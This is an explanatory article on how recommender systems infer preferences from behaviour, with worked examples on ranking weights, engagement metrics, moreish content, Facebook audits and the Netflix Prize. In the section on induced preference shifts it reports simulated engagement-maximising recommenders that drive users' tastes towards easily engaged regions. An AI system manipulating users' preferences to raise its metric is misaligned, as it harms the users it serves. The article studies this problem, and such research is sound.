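# How Recommender Systems Infer Preferences from Behaviour, and the Social Values Their Goals Carry

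## How a feed turns behaviour into a guess about preference

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user of an online service. The items can be videos, posts, films, songs, products or adverts, and a large platform usually runs separate systems for the main feed, the sidebar and the adverts. Unlike a search engine, a recommender system doesn't need a query. It uses records the company already has, mostly of behaviour, including what the user has clicked, watched or lingered on and what other people have done.

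Suppose Joan is scrolling through a social media app one evening. She stops for twelve seconds at a photograph of a loaded touring bicycle, then scrolls on without pressing anything. The next morning, a post about cycling down the Danube, by somebody she has never heard of, appears near the top of her feed. The steps between the pause and the post are much the same on all the big platforms. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, pieced them together from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. They admit that each kind of source has gaps, but they repeatedly found the same design. Companies don't publish many of the exact numbers.

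### What the app records

Joan's twelve seconds are a behavioural signal, meaning a recorded action that a company uses as evidence of interest. Clicks, likes, comments, shares, purchases and seconds watched are behavioural signals too. Engineers often call this evidence implicit feedback, because the user gives it in the course of doing something else. (A like sits a bit awkwardly here, since some people press the button in order to instruct the feed.)

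The first recommender systems asked people what they liked instead of inferring it from their behaviour. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a 2020 workshop with researchers, platform staff and journalists, traces the history back to GroupLens, which sorted messages on the discussion network Usenet in the mid-1990s. GroupLens asked readers for "single keystroke ratings" and used the ratings of similar readers to predict which messages each person would rate highly. Netflix's early recommendations used star ratings in a similar way. But it was hard to get people to rate every message or film, so designers turned to things people did anyway, such as clicking a headline or buying a product. By the mid-2000s, Google News was using each reader's click history to choose stories.

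Platforms collect far more data from users' behaviour than from ratings or surveys. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan (2023) estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records on more than half a million videos, assuming that videos average 20 seconds and half are skipped. That is far more than anyone would rate by hand. In 2016, YouTube's researchers said they trained their model on completed views instead of thumbs-up clicks or survey responses because they had "orders of magnitude more" data on views.

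Few people touch the settings either. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, most of whom said that only a few percent of users ever use a control over ranking, apart from following accounts. This low use doesn't show that users are content. The paper also cites an internal Meta document about hiding like counts, which found that 0.72% of users turned the feature on themselves, while 35% left it on when Meta had turned it on for them. The default setting seems to account for this nearly fiftyfold difference.

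### Learning from people who behave alike

Twelve seconds of one person's behaviour is weak evidence of what they prefer, so the system combines it with everyone else's. According to Narayanan, the system essentially predicts how a user will respond to a post from how similar users responded to similar posts.

A feed treats people as similar mainly if they have responded to the same posts, but also if they follow the same accounts or share a language or age group. It treats posts as similar if they concern the same topic or if the same people responded to them. Demographics help when an account is new, and content helps when a post is new. As responses accumulate, the feed relies mainly on behaviour to compare both people and posts.

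A recommender system can infer that Joan likes cycling without anyone at the company recording it. Narayanan gives a toy example in which some videos are funny, some are informative and some are both, and viewers differ in which they enjoy. An algorithm can recover these two hidden qualities in the videos, and the matching tastes in the viewers, using only a table of who liked what. One way to do this is matrix factorisation, which a Netflix contest made famous. The qualities don't have to be labelled, because the algorithm's only task is to fill in the empty cells of the table. Many current systems represent every user and every post as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where a short distance roughly means a good match. A model can also reconstruct something close to age, gender or race from viewing history alone, even if no one entered those traits.

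This is preference inference, which means estimating what a user wants from their own behaviour and other people's. The method estimates the probability that the user will do something, such as press a button or watch to the end, and someone still has to decide how that action relates to what the user wants. The probability is usually low. Narayanan puts the share of recommended posts that users engage with below 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. The systems are still useful to companies because weak regularities add up over millions of people.

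### From the whole stock of posts to one screen

When Joan opens the app, she expects posts at once, and no company can run its best model on billions of items in that time. Zou and Sun (2025) reviewed 228 industry papers in *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* and described the usual solution, a series of stages, as a compromise between quality and speed.

Automatic filters first remove items that break the law or the platform's rules, for all users. Then a fast, rough procedure gathers candidates. On a feed that mainly carries followed accounts, the candidates are roughly what those accounts have posted since the user's last visit. Elsewhere, a small model that needs little computation, sometimes trained to imitate the large one, searches all available items. Thorburn and colleagues put the usual number of candidates at about 500. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*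 (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), whose authors include staff of Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC, gives a range from a few hundred to a few thousand.

For each candidate, the large model estimates separate probabilities that Joan will like it, comment on it, share it and stay on it. It uses dozens or hundreds of facts about the post, Joan and the moment. Engineers train it on past behaviour and aim only for accuracy, so its output doesn't determine whether a comment is worth more than a like. That depends on the formula that combines the probabilities into a ranking score, the number that orders the items.

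Because the formula scores each post separately, it could rank ten posts about bicycles in a row. A final step therefore filters and reorders the list. Instagram's Explore page, for instance, lowers the scores of successive posts from the same author, and YouTube has experimented with limiting how many similar videos can appear close together. A separate system picks adverts by auction, and these go between the posts. The posts then appear on Joan's screen, and the app logs what she does with them.

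The system trains on that log, creating a feedback loop in which its recommendations shape the behaviour it learns from. The log has no record of whether Joan would have enjoyed a post that never reached her. Some platforms, notably TikTok, mix in unfamiliar material partly to find out whether users like it. People also pay more attention to posts near the top, so engineers have to separate the effect of a post's position from interest in the post itself.

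### Two posts and two sets of weights

In its simplest form, the ranking score is a weighted sum. The company multiplies the predicted chance of each behaviour by the weight it has given that behaviour, then adds up the results. This example uses invented figures for two candidates for Joan's feed: a friend's holiday photograph (Post A) and a stranger's complaint about cyclists (Post B).

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score with weights 1 and 1 | Score with weights 1 and 15 |
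|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Post B | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.55 |

If a like and a comment both count for 1, the photograph comes first. If the company raises the weight of a comment to 15, the complaint comes first, with about three times the photograph's score. The predictions about Joan are the same in both cases, and only the weight of a comment differs. A much smaller increase would also change the order. The scores are equal when 0.20 + 0.02*w* = 0.05 + 0.10*w*, which gives *w* = 1.875, so the complaint comes first whenever a comment counts for more than 1.875 likes.

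A comment could reasonably rank above or below a like as a sign of preference. Commenting takes more effort, and participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had generally found that longer and more effortful actions were better signs of whether a user would keep coming back. But people also comment on things they dislike. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by a working group of academics and industry veterans, classes comments as an ambiguous signal for this reason.

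Likes, comments, clicks and time spent are all forms of engagement, meaning behaviours that a platform counts as use of its service. Stray and colleagues add that companies pick these behaviours because they are thought to go along with value to the user, the platform or another party. An engagement-based feed ranks items by predicted engagement. No real platform ranks by engagement alone, and the full formula often has hundreds of other terms, including penalties for spam or low-quality news.

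Some weights are negative, such as the weight on pressing "See Fewer Posts Like This" on Instagram, and some differ from user to user. Staff may change the weights when the interface changes, because a bigger like button attracts more presses and each press then means less. Some companies let an algorithm tune the weights for retention, which is whether users keep coming back or keep subscribing. This is hard because testing many combinations would take many large, long experiments, and ordinary usage data mixes the effect of the posts with differences between the people who saw them. Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus among practitioners on how to tune weights for retention.

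Other systems use a neural network instead of fixed weights to produce the score. In the method Moehring and colleagues describe, staff write rules that assign a value to each past action, such as a post, like or follow, and the network learns to predict that value for new items. The weighting is harder to see from outside, but staff still choose how much each action counts.

### Where values enter

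A company's priorities shape a feed most visibly through the weights it gives to different actions. They also shape the earlier choice of which actions to record, which is easier to overlook. A feed cannot count an action that the app does not log, and a reaction without a button is hard to count. LinkedIn has an "Insightful" button, and researchers have proposed a "Respect" button for comments. A service can use such a button to promote posts that win respect from people who disagree with them. With only a like button, it would have to find another measure of that respect, and may never look for one.

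Exclusion also affects what users see. Moderation removes some posts, the search for candidates passes over nearly all the rest, and demotion leaves posts up but shows them to fewer people. Narayanan simulated demotion on a simplified network. Cutting the chance that a user would see a post in their feed by 10% hardly affected its reach, while a 20% cut reduced its reach tenfold. The figures would differ on a real platform, but they make it plausible that a mild demotion could greatly reduce a post's reach without its author noticing anything odd.

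An objective is the quantity that engineers train or tune a system to increase, but in a large company the word can refer to several things. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the terms in the ranking formula, the metrics that decide whether a new feature launches, the metrics a team is responsible for over six to twelve months, and the company's headline figures, such as revenue or daily users. The claim that a platform "maximises engagement" could be true of only some of these.

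Companies normally decide whether to launch a change using an A/B test, in which they show two versions of a product to random groups and compare a metric. These tests typically run for a week or two. Zou and Sun consider them so central to industrial practice that they excluded papers without one from their survey. They describe the deciding metrics as business metrics (revenue, engagement and efficiency). Stray and colleagues say that when a change improves one metric but harms another, staff negotiate how much of a loss to accept. They may then set a "guardrail", a limit on how much later changes can lower a metric.

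Facebook used survey answers to train a model that recognised posts users considered "bad for the world", and in early 2021 it wanted to demote those posts. According to Narayanan, who draws on leaked documents, the first version worked, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker version. Counting app openings in the decision was enough to produce this result, even if no one intended harm.

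The length of a test can change its result. Facebook once kept a random group of users on a formula that left out some quality terms, most importantly the penalties for clickbait and for sites stuffed with adverts. After a month these users were more active by most measures, and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years they were less active than everyone else, so a company that looked only at the first month would have concluded that the penalties were bad for business.

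Such tests miss some effects however long they run, because comparing two groups only works if what happens to one doesn't affect the other. If a feed damages public debate, it does so for both groups, and for people who have never installed the app, so the comparison may show no difference.

### A user's values, a post's values and an embedded value

"Value" has at least three senses in this literature, which are easy to confuse. A user's values, in the definition Stray and colleagues adopt, are "what a person or group of people consider important in life". Joan might care about quiet, or about her friends. A post can also express a value. *Alexandria* (2025) presents a library of 78 values and uses the word for anything of this kind that a post can express and a user may want to see more or less of. Post B, the complaint about cyclists, might express a concern for safety on the pavement.

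An embedded value is a priority among social goods that a system's design favours, whether or not anyone intended it. With comments at 15, Joan's feed puts argument ahead of friendly approval, even though Joan prefers quiet and even if the engineer who chose the number only meant to get people talking. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes the values in current feeds as "passively encoded as a byproduct of engagement optimization". *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) points to one likely bias in most systems, which centre on the individual user's experience and can serve it in ways that undermine things that matter to a society, such as support for democracy.

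A weight alone does not prove that a feed has a given embedded value. If the people around Joan comment mostly to wish each other a happy birthday, the same weight of 15 will promote birthday posts. One also has to look at which posts the feed promotes and to whom.

Sorting by time instead of prediction doesn't help either. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, so it favours whoever posts most often. Moehring and colleagues say it therefore rewards spam-like behaviour. Narayanan's view that no neutral design exists seems right, but some designs can still be better than others.

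### Who pays for the feed

In *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, Edelson argues that companies' business models drive their algorithm designers' decisions. The connection is direct when the business model is advertising, because more time in the app means more adverts on screen and more data for targeting them. Moehring and colleagues add that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage. Engagement-based ranking does increase usage. When Facebook and Instagram moved some users to a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the next three months.

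A subscription service earns the same fee whether a customer watches for one hour or forty, so it mainly cares whether the customer renews. But renewals are infrequent and take a long time to observe, and Stray and colleagues note that current designs handle long-term outcomes poorly. Engineers therefore have to rely on signals they can measure sooner.

A publicly funded broadcaster has a remit to fulfil, so it may use measures that don't come from audience behaviour. Sweden's public broadcaster, for example, asks its editors to rate each story for importance, public service value and lifespan. But Partnership on AI observes that engagement dominates recommendations even at the BBC, because a service with no engagement has no users, however it is funded.

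### What people do and what they say

Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what a person does, and stated preferences, which the person reports when asked. Stafford gives the standard case for trusting behaviour in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*: people say they would pay more for healthy food but order the cheap burger, or say they want independent bookshops in town but buy their books online. Stafford finds this argument only partly true.

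The boundary between inferred and stated preferences is not clear-cut. Moehring and colleagues count dwell time and clicks as inferred preferences and survey answers as stated ones, but they also count purchases as stated, even though a purchase is a behaviour. They think it matters at least as much whether an action is impulsive or deliberate, and whether its meaning is clear. They advise relying more on deliberate and clear signals, which would still allow a personalised feed.

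A platform also has to guess most users' stated preferences, because it can survey only a small sample of people. It trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. Cunningham and colleagues report on a workshop where one platform said that such predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, which is weak.

The reliance on behaviour rests on a moral argument that usually goes unstated. As Khosrowi and Beck (2026) reconstruct it in *Like It or Not*, recommender systems estimate people's preferences, and satisfying preferences makes people better off, so the recommendations are good for them. They reject this argument as a foundation for these systems. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani had earlier challenged its first step in an article summarised in CHAI's *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022), arguing that we cannot learn what someone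 wants, or what is best for them, by watching their choices. Joan, for example, may have stopped at that bicycle because it looked like the one somebody stole from her.

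## Where behaviour misleads about what people want

Joan's stolen bicycle would be a one-off mistake, but the assumption that choices reveal preferences also fails in more systematic ways. The assumption has lasted because there are still good reasons to rely on it.

### The case for trusting behaviour

Asking people what they want, instead of inferring it from their behaviour, has its own problems. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which users struggled to put their needs or motives into words when asked. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) points out that people's preferences may also depend on whether the question presents the options as gains or losses, and on when it is asked. If Joan asks for cycling posts on Monday and is sick of them by Friday, somebody has to decide whether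 Monday's answer, Friday's or an average of the two is what she really wants.

There is also a moral argument. Much of the paper by Lyngs and colleagues is a fictional meeting at a technology company whose software guides people's whole lives. Randy, a libertarian, defends the existing system, which gives cat videos to people who watch cat videos. When a colleague proposes poetry instead, he asks who they are to decide. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) describes the same dilemma in economists' terms. Deferring to people's choices respects their different wants but does little about their mistakes. To deal with the mistakes by nudging people towards better choices, someone must assume what is good for everybody.

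Even Randy would occasionally ask users whether they are doing what they most want to do, in case they are addicted. He is right to worry, because many models that infer goals from behaviour treat mistakes as random noise that would average out with enough data, while real mistakes often go in the same direction. Lyngs and colleagues give the example of a smoker who keeps trying and failing to quit. A model that treats the failures as noise could infer that this person truly prefers to smoke, and ten more years of data would strengthen that inference.

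### Staying long and gaining little

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The well-meaning host refills it, but the guest may have been hoping that the host would take it away. To separate this kind of error from greed, the paper assumes a company whose sole aim is to make its users better off, but which can observe only how long they stay.

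In their model, a user goes through a stream of items one at a time and has two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open the app at all, and looks ahead when deciding. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. If the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one before the reflective self gets a say. Four quantities describe the situation:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as that self is still interested.
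- *W* is the value of spending the same time on something else.
- *q*, the "span" of the content, is the chance after each item that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p*, its "moreishness", is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self.

A session then has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, the user consumes 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. Once the reflective self has had enough, the user stays for as long as the items keep hooking the impulsive self. That adds *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which costs *W* in lost time and brings nothing. So the expected session length *T* and the expected net benefit *S* are

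*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If *S* would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app, so *S* and *T* are both zero. The company in the model sees *T* but never *S*. Increasing either *q* or *p* makes sessions longer, but increasing *q* makes the user better off (as long as *v* is greater than *W*), while increasing *p* alone makes the user worse off.

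Kleinberg and colleagues plot their examples with *v* = 3 and *W* = 1. With *q* = 0.5 added as a starting point, the formulas give these results:

| Content | *p* | *q* | *v* | Items per session (*T*) | Net benefit (*S*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Better content | 0 | 0.75 | 3.25 | 4 | 9 |
| More moreish content | 0.67 | 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Even more moreish content | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

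Making content either better or more moreish (harder to stop consuming) doubles the session from two items to four. Better content raises the user's benefit from 4 to 9, while more moreish content cuts it from 4 to 2. In an A/B test that compared session lengths, the two changes would look equally good.

Moreishness isn't always bad. Suppose that whatever makes an item more gripping also makes it a bit more valuable, so that *v* = 3 + *p*. The net benefit then rises from 4 to about 4.17 as *p* increases to 0.29, then falls, reaching zero when *p* is about 0.85. Within this family of content, longer sessions therefore indicate a higher net benefit until *p* reaches 0.29, and a lower one after that.

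In this model, if the content that maximises engagement differs from the content that is best for the user, it is either more moreish, or has a longer span but a lower value per item, like a long series of instructional videos that could have been one short video. If nothing on offer is very moreish and everything has about the same value, a company that maximises engagement does nearly as well for its users as it could. Whether clicks and minutes are a decent guide to what users want therefore depends on the content, which the company can't judge from session lengths.

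In the model, people can also quit suddenly. At *p* = 0.8 the user consumes six items per visit and gains nothing overall. At 0.81 a visit would last slightly longer and leave the user worse off than not going, so the reflective self stops opening the app. As *p* rises, engagement therefore climbs steadily to about six items per visit and then drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the content that maximises engagement always leaves the user with exactly zero benefit, on the edge of quitting. They think this is why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users, but they offer no data on that.

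A company could look for other clues. If sessions get longer while fewer people visit, moreishness is a likely cause. If many users leave as soon as the app suggests a break, they were probably staying on impulse. If autoplay raises viewing of celebrity gossip far more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. Surveys can help too, and YouTube has used them for this.

This model is theoretical and simplified. Its users don't form habits, and they know accurately how much they gain from a typical visit. A more contentious assumption is that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones. Someone who scrolls for an hour after a night shift may be wasting that hour or resting, but in the model it counts as rest only if the reflective self sees it that way. Still, experiments on X have found the gap the model describes between engagement and users' stated preferences.

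### The inversion problem and hurried choices

The same difficulty arises outside social media. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes algorithms that predict one thing while their designers hope for another. A recommender system predicts clicks, but its designers hope to identify preferences. A system trained on a radiologist's work predicts what the radiologist would say in the moment, but the hospital would rather have the radiologist's considered judgement. In both cases, the designer has to work backwards from the behaviour to the state of mind that produced it, and predicting the behaviour more accurately doesn't achieve this.

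Some researchers are trying to work back from behaviour to motives directly. Zhao and colleagues built software that groups observations of a person's computer use and infers the motives behind them. Raters found its inferences much deeper than those of a rival method (1.17 against −0.37 on a scale from −3 to 3) but somewhat less accurate (1.30 against 1.72). In a further test, the software recorded twelve people's computer use for at least four days each, which gave it far more data than a feed normally has.

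If quick behaviour is a worse guide to preference than slow behaviour, systems trained on quick behaviour should copy more of people's faults. Agan, Davenport and colleagues tested this with prejudice in *Automating Automaticity* (2023), on the view that snap decisions are typically more prejudiced than deliberate ones. In their first experiment, 981 people each chose four films from a list of recommendations. The researchers randomly gave each recommendation a name that signalled the race and gender of the person making it. Some participants had fifteen minutes and a slow clock, while others had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds.

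Unhurried participants were 1.4 percentage points more likely to pick a film if the person recommending it belonged to their own group, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. For hurried participants, the difference was 3.1 points and clearly significant. The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones, and tested both on the same people, whose choices neither algorithm had been trained on. The algorithm trained on hurried choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than other recommendations, compared with about one place higher for the algorithm trained on unhurried choices.

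The second experiment, with 753 white men, is harder to interpret. Contrary to the prediction, the preference for own-group recommendations was slightly smaller with the rush (0.5 points) than without it (0.8 points), and neither figure was distinguishable from chance. Yet the algorithms again favoured the participants' own group, by 3.3 places after hurried training and 1.9 after unhurried training. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over many similar choices, which reduces noise and makes a small bias easier to detect. Ranking then magnifies the bias, because a tiny difference in predicted clicks can move an item several places. That is plausible, but an algorithm can also learn a chance pattern in a small set of data. A larger version with 1,600 white men, planned in a registration also titled *Automating Automaticity* (2025), could help to settle the matter, but the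 registration includes no results.

The team also audited Facebook, comparing the News Feed with People You May Know, which suggests new friends. In a survey of 300 users, people reported deliberating more when choosing friends than when reacting to posts. The researchers then asked 662 American users to rate how much they wanted to see the posts near the top of their feeds. Among posts that a user rated equally, the News Feed put those by friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher. The friend suggestions showed no detectable gap. With 200 users in India, and religion in place of race, the News Feed gap was 1.11 places. The friend suggestions again showed no detectable gap, although that estimate was less precise.

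This pattern fits the theory but doesn't isolate the cause, as Agan and colleagues accept. The two features differ in many ways besides how hastily people use them, and nobody outside Facebook can see exactly how either works. The measures also differed, because for friend suggestions the researchers asked how familiar the person was rather than how much the user wanted to see them.

One proposed remedy is to compare people's quick actions, such as hovering over a post, with slower ones, such as writing a comment. Most platforms log some of both. Without needing to know anyone's true preferences, a company could train a model to predict where the two differ, treat the difference as a sign of automatic bias, and correct the ranking for it.

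### What the log leaves out

Even carefully considered choices can mislead when people can choose only from what the feed shows them. The number of clicks on a topic is the number of times the feed showed it multiplied by the click rate. If Joan's feed shows her ninety cycling posts and ten gardening posts, and she clicks on one in ten of each, the log has nine cycling clicks and one gardening click. Dividing clicks by showings gives the same rate for both, which suggests she likes them equally. But if the feed never shows her a post about pottery, she has no click rate for it, and the system has to guess from other people's behaviour.

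This fault, which researchers call exposure bias, can add to the biases in people's choices. Agan and colleagues found signs of such a "double penalty" in a smaller group of Facebook users. People's own group accounted for 44.7% of the ten posts they most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten posts in their feed, and 59.9% of the last ten posts they had reacted to or commented on. The feed appears to add some bias, and users' quick reactions appear to add more. Those reactions then become training data. The three figures cover different sets of posts, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

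A simpler system with no personalisation shows the problem more clearly. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) recounts the MusicLab experiment (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006), in which participants evaluated songs by unknown artists. The site ranked the songs by how often earlier participants had downloaded them, so songs with an early lead moved up the list and more people noticed them. A few songs came to dominate, and a song's popularity varied widely between otherwise identical settings. Its quality, which the experimenters measured in a separate control condition, was a poor predictor of its success. The download counts were therefore a poor guide to preferences, because they mostly reflected which songs got lucky early.

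### When recommendations change preferences

Joan's behaviour can be a poor guide to her tastes, but a feed can also change them. A company that cares only about engagement may have a reason to let it. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because there is more content for them or because people who hold them respond more predictably. A system that optimises for long-term engagement can therefore score well by moving people towards the easier ones. Ordinary engagement metrics wouldn't show a problem even if the system completely replaced a user's preferences, as long as the user kept clicking.

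Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to estimate how a new recommender would change users' preferences before a company launches it. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose. The model estimates each user's preferences at the next step, and training adjusts the estimates until they reproduce the choices people made. They can then simulate a new recommender by generating a list, predicting the user's choice, updating the estimated preferences and repeating.

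Someone still has to decide which changes in preferences are bad. Carroll and colleagues avoid a full answer by naming some changes they consider fairly safe and penalising departures from them. One is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other is the change that random recommendations would produce, which they call the "natural" shift and use as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. The penalised system earns credit for how much the user likes items now and for how much the user would have liked them with the initial or natural preferences.

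They tested the method on simulated users, whose tastes are points on a circle and start close together. Users whose tastes are at two places on the circle choose less randomly, which makes them easier to engage. One recommender, called myopic, optimised only the next response. Others were trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to maximise engagement over the whole sequence. The scores below are totals, averaged over 1,000 simulated users.

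| Recommender | Engagement with current preferences | Same items judged by initial preferences | Same items judged by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement by driving nearly everyone's tastes to one region of the circle. On average, the original users would have slightly disliked the items it ended up serving. The myopic recommender had the same effect to a lesser degree, so a company can't avoid the problem by optimising only for the short term. With the penalty, users stayed much closer to the benchmarks. The recommenders ranked in the same order when the researchers trained them on their learned model of users, without access to the true rules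 of the simulation (15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without).

Engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, though a company might disagree. The penalised system was also trained on the same sum later used to evaluate it, so its high total shows that the training worked but gives little evidence about whether users would be better off.

A simulation like this can show that an incentive to shift preferences exists under certain conditions and that a penalty can counteract it there, but not how often those conditions hold. The researchers deliberately chose a setup in which reinforcement learning would act on the incentive, and they say nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence on preferences occurs in practice. Real people also change their tastes because they learn things about the world, and experimenters can't look up their true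 preferences to check the estimates. With these benchmarks, the method would probably also penalise a feed for introducing Joan to an unfamiliar kind of music that she came to love.

### Teaching the algorithm

Many people know that their feed responds to what they do, and some skip things they would like to watch so that they won't be shown more of the same. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how far ahead a user has to think for this to be worthwhile. In the model, the user again has two selves. The reflective self decides whether to engage with a recommendation, and the impulsive self determines for how long. The algorithm maximises the length of engagement.

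Suppose a user wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. The songs hold the user's attention for longer, so the algorithm prefers to play them. To get calm music, the user must refuse the songs often enough that they stop paying off for the algorithm, and each refusal gives up some enjoyment. Let *r*₁ be the reward from calm music and *r*₂ the smaller reward from the singer. Refusing is worthwhile only if the user's horizon, roughly the number of future recommendations the user takes into account, is longer than

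*r*₁/(*r*₁ − *r*₂)

To steer the algorithm, a user needs a horizon of more than five recommendations if the better item has a reward of 10 and the tempting item a reward of 8, and more than ten if the tempting item's reward is 9. A user with a shorter horizon gives in every time, and the algorithm keeps recommending what serves its objective. Steering is hardest when the tempting item is nearly as good as the better one, but that is also when the user loses least by failing.

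The condition applies when the algorithm's predictions are based mostly on people with other tastes. If enough users want calm music and consistently refuse the alternative, the algorithm offers calm music from the start. One person's ability to steer their feed therefore depends on how other users behave.

A way to signal disinterest at a small cost, such as an extra click, makes things easier, because the user no longer has to give up as much enjoyment to make the point. If the click costs *c*, and calm music holds the user for a fraction *k* of the time that the singer does, the required horizon falls to

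(*r*₁ − *kr*₂ + *c*)/(*r*₁ − *r*₂)

If the rewards are 10 and 8, the penalty for a click is 1, and a singer holds the user's attention twice as long (*k* = 0.5), the horizon falls from 5 to 3.5.

Users can in principle correct the system by planning ahead, but this is harder in practice than in Shirali's model. The model assumes that users know what each kind of content is worth to them and that the algorithm knows their strategies perfectly. Buttons for showing disinterest already exist, but few people use such controls. The people whom a feed serves worst, because they act on impulse, also seem the least likely to plan five recommendations ahead.

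### Lerman's synthesis

Lerman groups many of these faults under the term "functional misalignment", a systematic mismatch between what algorithms do well, predicting observable behaviour, and the human goals those predictions are supposed to serve. Quick emotional reactions are frequent and easy to predict, so training favours them over considered judgements. Feedback loops then amplify small early differences. On this account, the results across millions of people include political polarisation and distress among teenagers, even if each prediction is accurate.

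The evidence for the steps in this argument varies in strength. The MusicLab experiment showed that ranking by popularity can produce unequal and unpredictable outcomes. The claim that training favours quick reactions is plausible and fits the Facebook audits, but Lerman mostly argues for it from psychology. On polarisation, the paper cites research showing that emotional content spreads more widely, and models in which hostility between groups is enough to divide a population. The paper goes further in claiming that feeds are the mechanism that generates polarisation, and it explicitly presents this claim as an argument.

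The evidence on mental health is weaker still. Lerman acknowledges that researchers dispute whether social media causes the harm, and cites reviews that find an association. One study found that TikTok's algorithm showed users at risk of eating disorders more content about extreme dieting. This could be because the feed worsened their condition, because it responded to interests they already had, or both. Lerman suggests that feeds exploit a human tendency to copy high-status people, but the study did not test this hypothesis about these users.

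Lerman concludes that more behavioural data and better predictions won't close the gap and may widen it. This follows if the extra data are more of the same quick reactions, but not if they are slower signals or data on how quick and slow signals differ, which the Facebook auditors want companies to use. Lerman also argues that a company can't protect the stability of people's preferences by adding a term to an engagement objective, and that only limits on optimisation can protect it. But when Carroll and colleagues added such terms in a simulation, preferences stayed much closer to where they had started. Neither result settles what would happen on a real platform, and nobody has published a comparable test on one.

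## Netflix: from star ratings to viewing, under a subscription

In the mid-2000s, Netflix's main business was posting DVDs to customers, who rated films from one to five stars. These ratings gave it a large collection of deliberate opinions, which most platforms lack. In October 2006, the company offered $1 million to the first team that could predict the ratings 10% more accurately than its own software.

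### The Netflix Prize

Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009) describe the contest in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, written while their team was in the lead. Netflix gave the contestants more than 100 million ratings of more than 17,000 films by about 500,000 anonymous customers. The teams had to predict roughly 3 million other ratings that the company kept back. The judges scored entries by root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and real ratings. Netflix's software had an error of 0.9514 stars, and the grand prize required 0.8563 or less.

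In September 2009, Netflix awarded the prize to BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a merger of three teams that included Koren, Bell and Volinsky, for reducing the error by 10.06%. Another team matched its score but submitted twenty minutes later. After three years of work by thousands of teams, the error had fallen by about a tenth of a star. For comparison, predicting each film's average rating for every customer gives an error of about 1.05 stars.

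In the contest, a preference meant the number of stars a person would give a film after watching it. The scoring rule gave as much credit for telling a one-star film from a two-star film as for telling a four from a five, although only the second helps anyone choose what to watch. In 2007 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov identified some of the anonymous customers in the contest data by matching their ratings with public ones on the Internet Movie Database. Netflix dropped a planned second contest in 2010, after a lawsuit and privacy concerns at the Federal Trade Commission.

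### How matrix factorisation predicts a rating

Koren and colleagues' entries combined more than 100 sets of predictions, most of them from versions of matrix factorisation. In its standard form, the method adds four terms:

*predicted rating* = *μ* + *b*ᵢ + *b*ᵤ + *q*ᵢ · *p*ᵤ

- *μ* is the average of all ratings.
- *b*ᵢ, the item bias, is how far film *i* tends to score above or below that average.
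- *b*ᵤ, the user bias, is how generous or harsh user *u* tends to be.
- *q*ᵢ · *p*ᵤ is the product of two lists of numbers (vectors), one describing the film and the other the user's tastes.

Koren and colleagues illustrate the first three terms with a critical viewer and *Titanic*. If the average rating is 3.7 stars, and *Titanic* usually gets 0.5 stars more than average while this viewer usually gives 0.3 stars less, then the estimate is 3.9 stars.

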